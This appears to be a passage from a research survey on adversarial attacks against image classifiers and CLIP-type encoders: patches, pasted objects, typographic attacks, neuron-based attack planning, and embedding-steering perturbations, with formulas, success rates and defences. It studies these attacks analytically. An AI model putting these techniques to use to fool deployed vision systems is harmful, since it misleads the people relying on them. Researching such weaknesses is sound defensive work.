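Inception v3 recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. With the altered texture, it classified the turtle correctly in only 2 of the 100 photographs.

Athalye and colleagues chose the target classes at random, and "rifle" has no particular connection with turtles. The turtle is therefore best understood as a more robust pixel perturbation. It shows that an attack on an older network could still work in the physical world, but it provides little evidence about which concepts the network linked.

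### Why a sticker beats a real toaster

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used a variant of this method and dropped the requirement that people should hardly notice the change. Their patch p replaces part of the picture. If A(p, x, l, t) is picture x with the patch pasted at location l after transformation t, they look for the p that maximises

E over x, l and t of [ log P(target | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

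The average now runs over pictures as well as positions and transformations, so the patch has to work in scenes the attacker has never photographed. In the demonstration, VGG16 classified a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. After a printed sticker was placed on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

"Adversarial Patch" (Brown et al., 2017) optimised one version of its patch, a sticker meant to make classifiers mislabel a picture, on five ImageNet classifiers at once. To find out whether an attacker needs the target's weights, it optimised another version on four classifiers and tested it on the fifth. It tested each patch at several sizes, pasting it at random places on 400 random pictures for each size. The patches fooled classifiers that weren't used to design them, and to some extent a commercial phone app, but only when the sticker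 filled a large part of the picture.

For comparison, Brown and colleagues pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, which worked much less well than the optimised patch. They believe this is because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label even when it shows several things. A network trained on such labels has to learn which item is most conspicuous, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

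Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) report figures that support this in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. As a baseline, they pasted ordinary pictures of the target class over one sixteenth of other images. ResNet-50 gave the target class an average probability of 0.24%, only slightly above the 0.1% expected from an even guess among 1,000 classes. Ordinary pictures of that size therefore did little to make the network predict the target class.

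A written word may outweigh an apple in CLIP's classification in a similar way. If CLIP represents words more strongly than other content, as Teker and colleagues' colour tests suggest, a word could act as a patch that nobody has to optimise. Unlike a word, though, a typical patch shows nothing that people recognise, so a person could not tell by looking at it what target the attacker optimised it for.

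### A baseball that turns a whale into a shark

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) is the closest precedent for OpenAI's attack. The paper showed that pasting ordinary objects into photographs could change the answers of Inception v1, an older classifier. Three of its five authors, Carter, Schubert and Olah, later helped write the article on CLIP's multimodal neurons, which uses Inception v1 for comparison.

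To find suitable objects, they first made a map of what the network represents. They ran a million ImageNet pictures through it and recorded the activations at one random position in each. An algorithm placed similar activations close together on a flat map, which the researchers divided into cells. For each cell, they generated an image of what its average activation responds to. They also estimated how far the activations h at a position support a class c, using

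h · ∇ₕ score(c)

where the gradient ∇ₕ gives the change in the score for c as each activation increases. Comparing two similar classes on the map then showed which kinds of content the network used to tell them apart.

One cell that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" seemed to respond to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, and also to the red stitching on a baseball. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a picture of a grey whale, the model's classification changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball".

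An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let s be the strength of the stitching signal, and suppose that the scores are 10 for the whale, 9 + 2s for the shark and 2 + 5s for the baseball. Without a ball, s = 0 and the whale scores highest. At s = 1, the shark has the highest score with 11, against 10 for the whale and 7 for the baseball. At s = 3, the baseball has the highest score with 17, against 15 for the shark. The example suggests that such attacks should work best between similar classes, because the pasted object only has to close a small gap and can do so before its own class scores highest.

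Carter and colleagues then made ten patches for each pair of classes and tried them on 1,000 pictures from the original class. The patches changed the classification to the target class in about two out of five pictures. When they chose the best of the four corners and the best size for each picture, the rate rose to about one in two. They also compared each patch with one made of random noise, to check whether their patch did more than cover part of the original object.

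The baseball patch's success rate of two in five is close to the 36.4% that Goh and colleagues later reported for using dollar signs to get images classified as "piggy bank". But the baseball's task was easier, because it only had to turn one large sea animal into another, while the dollar signs had to work on pictures from all over ImageNet. Carter and colleagues tested a single network and warned that many comparisons between classes yield no working patch.

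They considered adversarial patches far more reliable than their own attacks. Their attacks interested them because people had devised them by understanding the model, and because the attacks seemed to act "at a higher level of abstraction". OpenAI later said much the same about CLIP.

Their examples differ in how abstract they are, however. The baseball works because its stitching looks like a mouth full of teeth. Another patch, resembling part of a steam train, changed the network's label from "snorkel" to "scuba diver", apparently because the network used its locomotive detectors to recognise shiny air tanks. In both cases, one detector responds to unrelated things that look alike, much as a polysemantic neuron does.

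In a third example, Carter and colleagues added noodles to a picture of a frying pan, and the network's classification shifted towards "wok", although noodles do not look like a wok. They suspected that the training photographs showed more noodles in woks than in frying pans. Such a link, learned from pictures alone, would resemble the one OpenAI found between dollar signs and piggy banks. The noodles were a weaker attack than the baseball and lowered the score for the original class less.

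### Finding pasted objects automatically

The 2019 attacks depended on people spotting promising objects on a map. Casper and colleagues found a more direct method in 2021. They optimised patches as Brown and colleagues had, but did so by changing the internal activations of BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures, rather than pixels. The resulting patches contained shapes and colours that people could describe. Ten of them still had some effect when printed and photographed beside nine household objects, with an average confidence of 31% in the attacker's label.

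They then used the patches as clues. A patch that made ResNet-50 classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, so they pasted a traffic light onto a picture of a bee. The network had classified the original as a bee with 55% confidence, and it classified the new picture as a fly with 97% confidence. This case was striking, and they generally showed only the six most successful pictures out of 50, so the results are good evidence that such combinations exist but not of how common they are.

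Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, measured this by automating the search. Their program first optimises ten artificial patches for a pair of classes. It records the activations they produce in the network's second-to-last layer, then searches 265,457 ordinary pictures for the 300 with the most similar activations. It discards any picture for which the target class is already among the network's ten highest guesses, to avoid just pasting in the target. Finally, it tests the 300 candidates on 50 pictures of the original class and keeps the best ten.

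The program found working patches for all nine successful attacks on ImageNet classifiers that the researchers knew of, including three from the activation atlas. The researchers then paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with. The program selected 50,000 patches of unrelated objects for these pairs, and 6.9% of them changed the network's answer to the target class at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from pictures of the target class and screened in the same way.

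Pasted pictures rarely worked reliably when the two classes were unrelated. The researchers tested this by pairing ten kinds of clothing with ten traffic-related objects, to represent a car's camera failing to recognise a pedestrian. Only one of 1,000 pasted pictures worked on at least half of the photographs, although 54% worked on at least one. Optimised patches usually worked on more than half. A follow-up, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), notes that attackers can often optimise a patch for any pair of classes, but that its authors knew of no earlier pasted object that worked across a whole class when the two classes were unrelated.

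The individual examples fall into the same two groups as those from 2019. Some errors come from similar appearance, as when black and white birds made the network report a killer whale, or parallel lines made it report a spatula. Others seem to come from association, as when a cat pasted onto an envelope made it report a carton, or a young child on a tandem made it report a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute these errors to biases in the training pictures, in which cats presumably often sit in boxes.

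An ordinary classifier can therefore learn to associate one object with another and make mistakes because of it. This weakens OpenAI's historical claim if "concepts" includes such associations. It also suggests that the associations do not require multimodal neurons, since these attacks involve no written words or drawings.

### Writing as a texture

Older classifiers may have confused stitching with teeth because they relied heavily on surface detail. In 2018, Geirhos and others tested networks on pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified the pictures by texture, whereas people mostly went by shape. A small patch with the right texture can mislead such a classifier even if the patch comes from the wrong object.

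Writing can be such a texture too. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) stamped random seven-character strings on copies of 998 ImageNet pictures, using Chinese, Latin, Hindi or numeric characters. They tested 20 ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to early vision transformers, and measured how reliably each class's score separated the stamped pictures from the originals.

Latin letters raised the scores of classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", as expected for things that have writing on them. Chinese characters had a much stronger effect, most of all on classes such as "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet (Inception v1), up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to Chinese characters. Bykov and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that transparent Chinese watermarks lowered the performance of ImageNet classifiers by 10.6% on average.

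The likely cause is the training data. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how ImageNet photographs of cartons often have Chinese watermarks across the middle, which VGG16 uses to recognise cartons. In that sense, people could have used writing to fool a classifier well before 2021. But the strings that Bykov and colleagues used were random, so the networks were responding to the kind of script rather than to any particular word. An attacker could use the script to push a picture towards "carton", but could not make the network predict "iPod" by writing that word.

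Label-trained networks might still have learned to recognize a few printed words. ImageNet has an ambulance class, for instance, and ambulances usually have the word "ambulance" on them. Noever and Miller Noever's test of ResNeXt with the word "spider" is evidence against this, but it used very few pictures. A larger test would print all the class names on ImageNet photographs and record how often a label-trained classifier predicts the class named by the printed word. No one seems to have published such a test.

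### Encoders trained without captions

More recent encoders allow a better comparison, because some learn rich representations of objects from pictures alone. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, one of these picture-only methods, with the same architecture and data, and the two reached similar accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP's embeddings were more sensitive to object categories and text, and DINO's to colours and styles. As the image encoder in a vision-language model, CLIP did better on text-heavy questions, while DINO did slightly better on mainly visual ones. This suggests that captions, and not only CLIP's enormous training set, make an encoder sensitive to writing, though the study does not test texture against shape.

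In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tested such an encoder on pictures containing misleading words. They trained small classifiers for ten ImageNet categories on the unchanged outputs of three encoders: CLIP, SigLIP (which also learns from captions) and DINOv2 (which does not). During training, they added the correct class name to the pictures as a transparent watermark, so every classifier could use the word to predict the class. They then added the name of a wrong class to test pictures. The table gives the resulting drop in accuracy in percentage points.

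| Picture | Added word | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | husky | 42 | 16 | 0 |
| Goldfish | church | 24 | 12 | 0 |

With 50 test pictures per class, the largest drop is about 21 pictures. Zaigrajew and colleagues chose these two pairs because the words affected them so strongly, so the figures for CLIP and SigLIP overstate the typical effect. The zeros for DINOv2 are more informative, because its classifier could have learned from the words but its predictions did not follow them. Encoder size is unlikely to explain the zeros either, because the DINOv2 and SigLIP models were similar in size and smaller than the CLIP model.

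DINOv2 is newer than CLIP, but it is a useful control for the causal claim. Its representations are quite abstract, since it groups pictures by the kind of object they show, yet misleading words had no effect on it. Abstract representations of objects are evidently not enough for a typographic attack to work, and the encoder must also link the written word to the object. *Dyslexify* attributes CLIP's vulnerability to its reliance on text during training.

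That link can form without captions, however. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested 14 models, including DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. They printed each word w on 96 background pictures. For each background s, they made a control picture in which a scrambled patch of the same size replaced the letters. If f is the encoder's output, the direction for the word is

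τ(w) = average over s of [ f(s with w) − f(s with scrambled w) ] − the same average over all words

They computed a direction for each kind of object in a similar way, by subtracting the average output for all classes from the average output for photographs of that object. The cosine between the two directions shows whether, say, the printed word "tiger" moves the output the same way as a photograph of a tiger.

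| Encoder | Captions in training | Average cosine between word and object | Object among the ten closest of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B | Yes | 0.237 | 85.5% |
| DINOv3-H | No | 0.234 | 64.5% |
| DINOv3-7B | No | 0.120 | 32.5% |
| DINOv2-G | No | 0.001 | 0.5% |
| Untrained network | No | 0.005 | 0.5% |

In DINOv3-H, the closest object direction was the right one for more than half of the 200 class names. The result hardly changed when Gjølbye and colleagues used only photographs in which a detector found no text (average cosine 0.230), so the encoder was not just matching a printed word with the same word on the object. The encoders also captured relations between words. A country's capital was among the ten words closest to the country's name 60% of the time in both large DINOv3 models, compared with 55% in CLIP-B.

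It is unclear where DINOv3 got this knowledge. Its training pictures come mainly from public Instagram posts, many of which presumably contain text, and the model could have learned to associate words with the objects around them or with other words in the same picture. Model size alone does not explain it, since two other large encoders trained without captions showed no such link.

Gjølbye and colleagues studied representations and did not attack a classifier, so it is unknown whether the word "husky" on a cat would mislead DINOv3-H. It is plausible, because the model's average cosine is almost the same as CLIP's. Repeating Zaigrajew and colleagues' test on DINOv3-H would settle the question. If the attack worked, training on captions would be only one way for a model to acquire the weakness, and OpenAI's emphasis on abstraction would be more convincing than an explanation based on caption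 training.

### How much of the attack was new

The attacks differ in what they require of the attacker and in how well they can be defended against. *PatchCleanser* (2021) offers a certified defence against patches, which guarantees for some pictures that no patch up to a chosen size can change the model's answer. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) provides patches optimised on several models at once, so that researchers can test how well other models resist them. Defences against pasted objects mostly deal with one association at a time. For example, Bykov and colleagues retrained the last layer of a classifier without the 0.5% of that layer's inputs that were most sensitive to Chinese characters, which greatly reduced their effect.

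| | Pixel perturbation | Adversarial patch | Pasted object | Typographic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights of the target or a similar model, or many queries | The same to design it, then only a printer | Weights or a study of the network to find a pair that works, none to reuse it | None |
| Visibility | Hard to see | Obvious, usually meaningless to people | Obvious and recognisable | Obvious and readable |
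| Physical use | Fragile unless optimised over many viewpoints | Works when printed | Plausible, but the studies edited image files | Works with pen and paper |
| Transfer between models | Common, though often not to the chosen label | Works on some models left out of its design | Little tested; Chinese watermarks affect nearly all of 20 classifiers | Works on many CLIP-type encoders; no effect on DINOv2 in two cases |
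| Known remedy | Training on attacked pictures, a partial remedy | Certified defences, up to a set patch size | No general one | Switching off text heads, at some cost to reading |

OpenAI's claim that its attack had not appeared in earlier systems holds for written words, since no older attack let someone choose a wrong answer by writing it down, but not for concepts in general. People had already used their understanding of Inception v1 to fool it with everyday objects in 2019, and at least one of those attacks relied on an association rather than a visual likeness.

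CLIP also made such attacks much easier to plan. The baseball effect was discovered in one network, and nobody would have guessed it from knowing what whales and sharks are. Someone attacking CLIP can choose a word by its meaning, even if it is unrelated to the object in the picture. The word "pizza" worked on a chihuahua, while pasted objects seldom worked between unrelated classes in an ordinary classifier. This wider range probably describes what changed in 2021 better than the arrival of concepts does, although no study has yet tested the same pasted objects and printed words on both kinds of network.

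## Whether concepts other than written words can be exploited

CLIP's multimodal neurons respond to both words and pictures, so if abstraction makes the model vulnerable, a picture should be able to mislead it much as a word can. If the vulnerability instead comes from CLIP's ability to read text, a picture without writing should be harmless. OpenAI's own attacks cannot distinguish between these explanations because they all used typed characters, including the dollar signs that activate the finance neuron.

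Attacks that use pictures are hard to compare fairly with attacks that use text. If an attacker writes "iPod" on an apple, the answer "iPod" is wrong, but it would be reasonable if a real iPod were beside the apple. An attacker who uses pictures therefore needs something that CLIP associates with the wrong class but that isn't an example of it, as Inception v1 associated noodles with woks. The closest comparison is with text that suggests the wrong class without naming it, such as "$$$" for "piggy bank", which worked on 36.4% of images.

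### From a neuron to a list of words

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found such associations automatically. They studied the neurons in ViT-B/32's MLP layers, which process each image position separately between attention layers. These neurons are hard to study individually because each adds almost nothing directly to the embedding, and switching one off reveals little since many others encode the same concept.

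The researchers therefore followed a route in between. A neuron adds something to the vector at each position, and attention heads in later layers carry part of it to the class token. They call the result the neuron's second-order effect on the embedding of picture I:

φ(I) = Σ over later heads Σᵢ pᵢ(I) · aᵢ(I) · (P W w)

Here pᵢ is the neuron's activation at position i, and aᵢ is the weight that the class token gives to that position through a particular head. The vector w is what the neuron adds per unit of activation, W is the head's fixed matrix, and P is the final multiplication that produces the embedding. Only p and a depend on the picture. If a neuron's activation on one patch is 2.0 and a head gives that patch a weight of 0.3, the head adds 0.6 times a fixed vector to the embedding.

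The largest effects came from layers 8 to 10 of the network's 12. Each neuron mattered for fewer than 2% of pictures, and replacing its effect with a single direction r in the embedding space barely reduced accuracy on ImageNet.

Because CLIP puts pictures and texts in the same space, this direction can be described in words. Gandelsman and colleagues took the 30,000 most common English words and looked for a small set whose text embeddings tⱼ add up to roughly the same direction:

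r ≈ γ₁t₁ + γ₂t₂ + … + γₘtₘ

The coefficients γ say how much of each word to use. With 128 texts per neuron, the reconstructed directions gave nearly the original accuracy.

For neuron 2914 in layer 9, the top four words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". When the researchers used descriptions of pictures instead of single words, the list included a stretch limousine and a pinstriped suit, but also the neck folds of a bullmastiff. So a yacht that activates this neuron also moves the embedding towards a type of car.

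### From the words to a misclassified picture

To plan an attack, Gandelsman and colleagues start with the class the picture will really show and the class they want CLIP to report. One of their illustrations is a cat that CLIP should take for a dog. They subtract one text embedding from the other,

v = t(dog) − t(cat)

and select the 100 neurons from layers 8 to 10 whose directions align most closely with v, in either sense. Each word j in the descriptions of these neurons then gets a score:

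score(j) = Σₙ γⱼ,ₙ · (v · rₙ)

A word scores highly if it has large coefficients in the descriptions of neurons that favour "dog" over "cat". As an invented example, suppose "elephant" has a coefficient of 0.4 in the description of a neuron with v · r = 0.30, and 0.2 in that of another with v · r = −0.10. Its score is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10. If "carpet" appears only in the first neuron's description, with a coefficient of 0.05, it scores 0.015. "Elephant" is therefore the more promising cue, even though people don't confuse elephants with dogs.

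The language model LLaMA3 is given the 25 best words and prompted to write short picture descriptions that contain the true class and as many of the words as possible, but not the wrong class or its synonyms. For example, a description might place a cat next to an elephant. The image generator DeepFloyd IF makes ten pictures from each of ten descriptions, and CLIP then classifies each picture as "cat" or "dog". If a picture of the cat alone would have a cosine similarity of 0.26 with "cat" and 0.24 with "dog", adding the elephant only has to shift the difference by slightly more than 0.02 for CLIP to choose "dog".

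The researchers measured success on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and repeated each experiment three times. They removed by hand any pictures that showed the wrong class or left out the true one. The table gives the number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP.

| True class and wrong answer | Words from random neurons | Words from neurons' overall effects | Words closest to v | Words from second-order effects |
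|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, taken for a deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird, taken for a frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship, taken for a truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship, taken for a car | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

A fifth attack, which made CLIP classify horses as cars, worked on 5.3% of pictures. Attacks using random neurons almost never worked, so a strange or crowded scene is not enough to cause these errors. The method clearly beat choosing words close to v for dogs and for ships classified as trucks. Its advantage is less certain for birds, where the success rate varied by 4.5 percentage points between runs.

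In the examples analysed, the added objects contributed most to the wrong answer and the true object contributed least. This is good evidence that pictures can exploit CLIP's associations. But the success rates are low, especially since CLIP had only two labels to choose from. Except for the dogs, they are also far below the 45% that OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* reports for noodles in the older classifier. The tests differ too much to show that CLIP is safer, but they give no sign that its greater abstraction made pictorial attacks easier.

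Written words may also have contributed to the attack's success. The instructions to LLaMA3 suggested that a place such as Paris could appear as a landmark or as a sign with its name on it, so some generated pictures may have contained words. Repeating the attack with CLIP's text heads switched off would show how much the words contributed.

### Symbols, logos and names

Noever and Miller Noever tested CLIP on symbols that contain no letters. CLIP labeled a caduceus, the staff with two intertwined snakes that often stands for medicine, as "stethoscope", while ResNeXt, an ordinary classifier used for comparison, labeled it as a hook. CLIP, but not ResNeXt, labeled a plus sign in a circle as "ambulance". Stethoscopes and ambulances don't look like these symbols, so CLIP must have learned the connections from how people use the symbols. But it missed other connections, labeling the rod of Asclepius,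 a staff with one snake that is historically the better medical symbol, as "hook" and a drawing of DNA as "abacus".

These symbols were the main content of the picture, and CLIP had to choose from the ImageNet categories, so "stethoscope" was a reasonable choice for a medical emblem. To show that the association is dangerous, one would have to put the caduceus on something else, such as a van, and find that CLIP no longer recognised the van.

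The experiments with money come closer to exploiting a concept other than written words. CLIP called a dollar bill a "wallet" and a sign asking for help with hunger a "doormat". When the researchers put dollar signs over the words "hungry, need help", CLIP's label was "piggy bank". The dollar signs outweighed a readable message, so CLIP doesn't simply follow whatever words are present. But a dollar sign is a written character, and the text heads may carry it to the class token as they carry letters.

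Logos usually mix pictures with writing. For a Hawaiian Airlines logo, CLIP gave an answer related to planes only when the company's name was visible. Without the name, it also failed to recognise the flower in the design, and changing only the colours could change its answer to something like "sea anemone".

CLIP also mistook a photograph of the singer Meat Loaf for the dish. If the photograph contained no writing, CLIP must have connected the face with the singer's name and the name with the dish. An error like this comes from language but does not require the model to read anything in the picture, so switching off the text heads would probably not prevent it.

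Each of these is a single demonstration without a success rate. They show that CLIP can connect a picture with a concept through convention or a shared name, but not how often an attacker could exploit that connection.

### Unexpected cues in ordinary pictures

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) looked for misleading associations in unaltered pictures. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary like the one Liu and colleagues built for attention heads. It had 30,000 components, at most 64 of which were active for each picture. Some components responded to car logos, watermarks, captions or the look of clip art.

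To find out which components affected an answer, they estimated how much the score y for a label would fall without component j:

Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ

where aⱼ is the component's activation. Up to a scale factor, this works out as aⱼ · [cos(cⱼ, t) − y · cos(cⱼ, x)], where cⱼ is the component's direction in the embedding space, t the text embedding and x the image embedding. If the two cosines are 0.20 and 0.40 and y is 0.25, the bracket is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. The subtraction is needed because a stronger component also lengthens the embedding, which reduces the relative weight of everything else in it.

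They then computed R for real members of each ImageNet class, recorded its mean and standard deviation, and searched for pictures of other things that scored highly for the class. They treated a component as suspicious if its R was more than three standard deviations above the mean. For example, if a component normally contributes 0.010 to a class, with a standard deviation of 0.004, a contribution of 0.025 would be suspicious because it is 3.75 standard deviations above the mean.

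Dreyer and colleagues checked the suspicious components in ViT-B/16 by hand and identified 232 cases. Of these, 76 involved a word with two meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine. Another 78 involved compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", where part of the label matches something else. Writing in the picture accounted for 21 cases, and misleading visual associations for the remaining 57.

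Visual associations were thus more common than written words among these errors, but about two thirds of the cases came from ambiguous labels. When CLIP gives a construction machine a high score for "crane", a word that also names a bird, its image network may have represented the machine correctly. The counts also depend on the pictures used, and ImageNet photographs seldom contain misleading words.

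The researchers tested whether better labels would help. They measured the AUROC, the chance that a real member of a class scores higher than a misleading picture, where 1 means perfect separation. The table shows how the AUROC changed.

| Cause of the error | Label in a sentence | Longer class name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with two meanings | +0.020 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound noun | −0.001 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
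| Writing in the picture | +0.063 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Visual association | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

Better wording of the labels reduced errors caused by text in the picture but made no difference to errors from visual associations. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a longer label weakens the match with a short piece of text. This fits the spelling explanation from Materzyńska and colleagues' work and gives another reason to think that written and pictorial cues mislead CLIP in partly different ways.

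Linear probes on the same CLIP image embeddings handled ambiguity and writing better than CLIP's text labels did, but handled visual associations worse. A probe can learn any coincidental pattern in its labelled training images, so the danger of an association depends on the classifier as well as the embedding.

Dreyer and colleagues trained a probe on WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions, to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions. A red tint in the background counted as evidence against melanoma. When the researchers made the images redder, the probe's accuracy on melanoma fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The change involved no written words, but a red tint is not really a high-level concept.

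They reduced the problem without changing the image network. They found the direction u in the embedding that separates redder pictures from less red ones, and trained a new probe on altered embeddings

x′ = x + α(p − 0.5)u

with α = 0.5 and p drawn at random between 0 and 1. Redness then varied at random during training and was less useful as a clue. Making the pictures redder now lowered accuracy on melanoma by only 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

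### When the wrong answer is already close

The success of a written-word attack also depends on the picture underneath. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) describes an attacker who submits many pictures to a system. The attacker avoids repeating words, because repetition might alert a moderator, and so has to decide which word to put on which picture.

The study used 579 one-word ImageNet labels and 30,940 pictures that an OpenCLIP model had classified correctly. Attacks worked more often when the embeddings of the word and the unaltered picture had a higher cosine similarity, whether the word was strong, moderate or weak. Pictures that CLIP had classified with high confidence were harder to attack. Matching words to pictures by similarity raised the success rate by 21% compared with random matching. The similarities calculated with CLIP also helped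 in attacks on InstructBLIP, a vision-language model.

This may simply be because similar concepts lie close together in the embedding, so a similar wrong label already scores almost as high as the correct one and needs only a small increase to overtake it. The same explanation applied to the baseball on the whale. Suppose "cat" scores 0.26 for a picture of a cat, "tiger" 0.23 and "truck" 0.15. A word that adds 0.05 to the score of its own label is enough for "tiger" to overtake "cat" but not for "truck", even if CLIP only matches spelling and the attack does not work through meaning. The same arithmetic applies to pixel perturbations, so the result does not favour any of the three accounts.

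Wang and colleagues also point out that imperfect training can leave classes close together in CLIP's embedding even when people would never confuse them. They counted every wrong answer as a successful attack, because in a fair number of cases the word written on the picture changed its classification to a class other than the one the word named.

### Why unrelated things overlap

Some overlaps come from spelling. Goh and colleagues described "conjoined" neurons, such as one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their first letters. CLIP learns to match image embeddings to text embeddings, so captions can connect these concepts even in pictures without writing. A network trained only on pictures would not have this reason to group Philadelphia with the Philippines.

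Other overlaps may come from a lack of space. A layer with 1,024 neurons has room for only 1,024 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to store more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept is spread over many neurons, which makes the neurons polysemantic. In ViT-L/14, whose class token has 1,024 numbers, Dreyer and colleagues found 17,455 components that were active often enough to study. Many were variants of the same thing, but together they covered 5,363 different labels.

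Superposition causes interference between concepts. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√1024, or 0.03, so each concept slightly activates the others. If 64 components are active with a strength of 1 and their interference with another concept is random, it adds up to about √64 × 0.03, or 0.25. An attacker who could choose 64 components that all interfere in the same direction would get 64 × 0.03, or about 2, which is twice the signal of a concept that is present. Finding such a combination would require a computer and the model's weights, and the resulting picture might make no sense to a person.

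Finally, some things overlap because they occur together. Cranes and building sites appear in the same photographs, and yachts and limousines probably appear on the same websites about expensive holidays. Writing also occurs alongside other things. Half of the pictures in LAION-2B, the collection used to train Wang and colleagues' OpenCLIP model, contain text, according to research they cite. A network that ignored such regularities would be worse at matching pictures with captions.

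The cause of an overlap matters for security. If the overlap comes from spelling or web data, an attacker can guess it, and it should appear in other encoders trained on similar data. If it comes from superposition, it may differ between training runs, and an attacker would have to examine the particular model. Testing the cues that Gandelsman and colleagues found in ViT-B/32 on separately trained encoders would help distinguish these possibilities.

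### Whether neurons really mix unrelated concepts

Recent work casts doubt on superposition as the usual cause. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the evidence for it. Cammarata also co-wrote the 2021 article on CLIP's multimodal neurons.

The best-known example was the neuron in Inception v1 that responds to both cats' heads and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks that it responds to a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that pool tables activate it too. On this account, a neuron starts with one pattern and acquires related ones during training, so even patterns that seem to have nothing in common are related. Cammarata blames the confusing last layers of Inception v1 on flaws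 in the network's design. In a network with an improved design but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also examined language models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, with each neuron's positive and negative activations counted separately. About 90% of these had one main function, 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In a sample of 500 neurons from the older GPT-2 XL, about 70% had one main meaning.

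Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that this definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a revision to the essay, which clarifies that the V-shape neuron still detects both cats and cars. The disagreement therefore matters less to an attacker, because a classifier that relied on this neuron alone could still confuse the two, even if there is a sensible reason for the overlap.

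Neuron 2914 in CLIP can be read in the same way. Yachts, motorhomes, limousines, cabriolets and pinstriped suits all suggest wealth or leisure, and "Cirrus" is a make of private aircraft as well as a cloud. Only the bullmastiff is hard to fit in. The method may also make a neuron look more mixed than it is, because it describes each direction with up to 128 texts, some of which may only correct small errors left by the others. If the neuron does represent luxury, its overlap between boats and cars comes from an abstract idea, as in OpenAI's explanation, rather than from a shortage of neurons.

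It is unclear how far these findings apply to CLIP. Inception v1 learned from labelled photographs and GPT-2 XL from text alone, whereas CLIP's image network learned to match pictures with captions. Concepts in CLIP can therefore overlap because they share a name, which an ordinary image classifier has no way to learn. Cammarata's family resemblances might also explain this overlap, since one language neuron in the essay responds to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", much as the conjoined neuron connects Philadelphia with Philip. Nobody knows how many of the nine CLIP neurons that Goh and colleagues judged polysemantic in 2021 would look like a single family today.

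## Whether a shared image-text embedding makes pixel attacks worse

An ordinary ImageNet classifier has only 1,000 possible labels, so an attacker who perturbs an image has 999 wrong ones to choose from. CLIP compares images with text, so the attacker can aim an image at any sentence. An error in a CLIP-type encoder may also carry over to every vision-language model or image generator built on it. A shared image-text embedding may therefore have made pixel perturbations more harmful, although they predate CLIP.

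Attackers had some freedom to choose a target before shared embeddings. Feature-matching attacks could copy the activations of any guide image, and the attack by Rozsa and colleagues could aim for any list of activations. But the attacker needed a picture of the target or had to know which activations to aim for. With a shared embedding, the attacker can describe the target in a sentence, and the text network converts it into an embedding to aim for.

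### Steering a picture towards a sentence

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two encoders that extend CLIP's approach to sound. For a picture x and a target text y, they look for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise 1 − cos(f(x + δ), g(y)) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here f is the image network, g is the text network and ε is the largest change allowed to a pixel value. The formula does not depend on a list of labels or a task. It also works with sounds if f or g is the sound network.

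The experiment paired 100 ImageNet pictures with randomly chosen wrong labels. The table shows the average cosine similarity between picture and text, and how often zero-shot classification gave the label in question.

| Picture and text | ImageBind cosine | ImageBind answer | AudioCLIP cosine | AudioCLIP answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture, true label | 0.29 | 67% | 0.14 | 27% |
| Unaltered picture, target label | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
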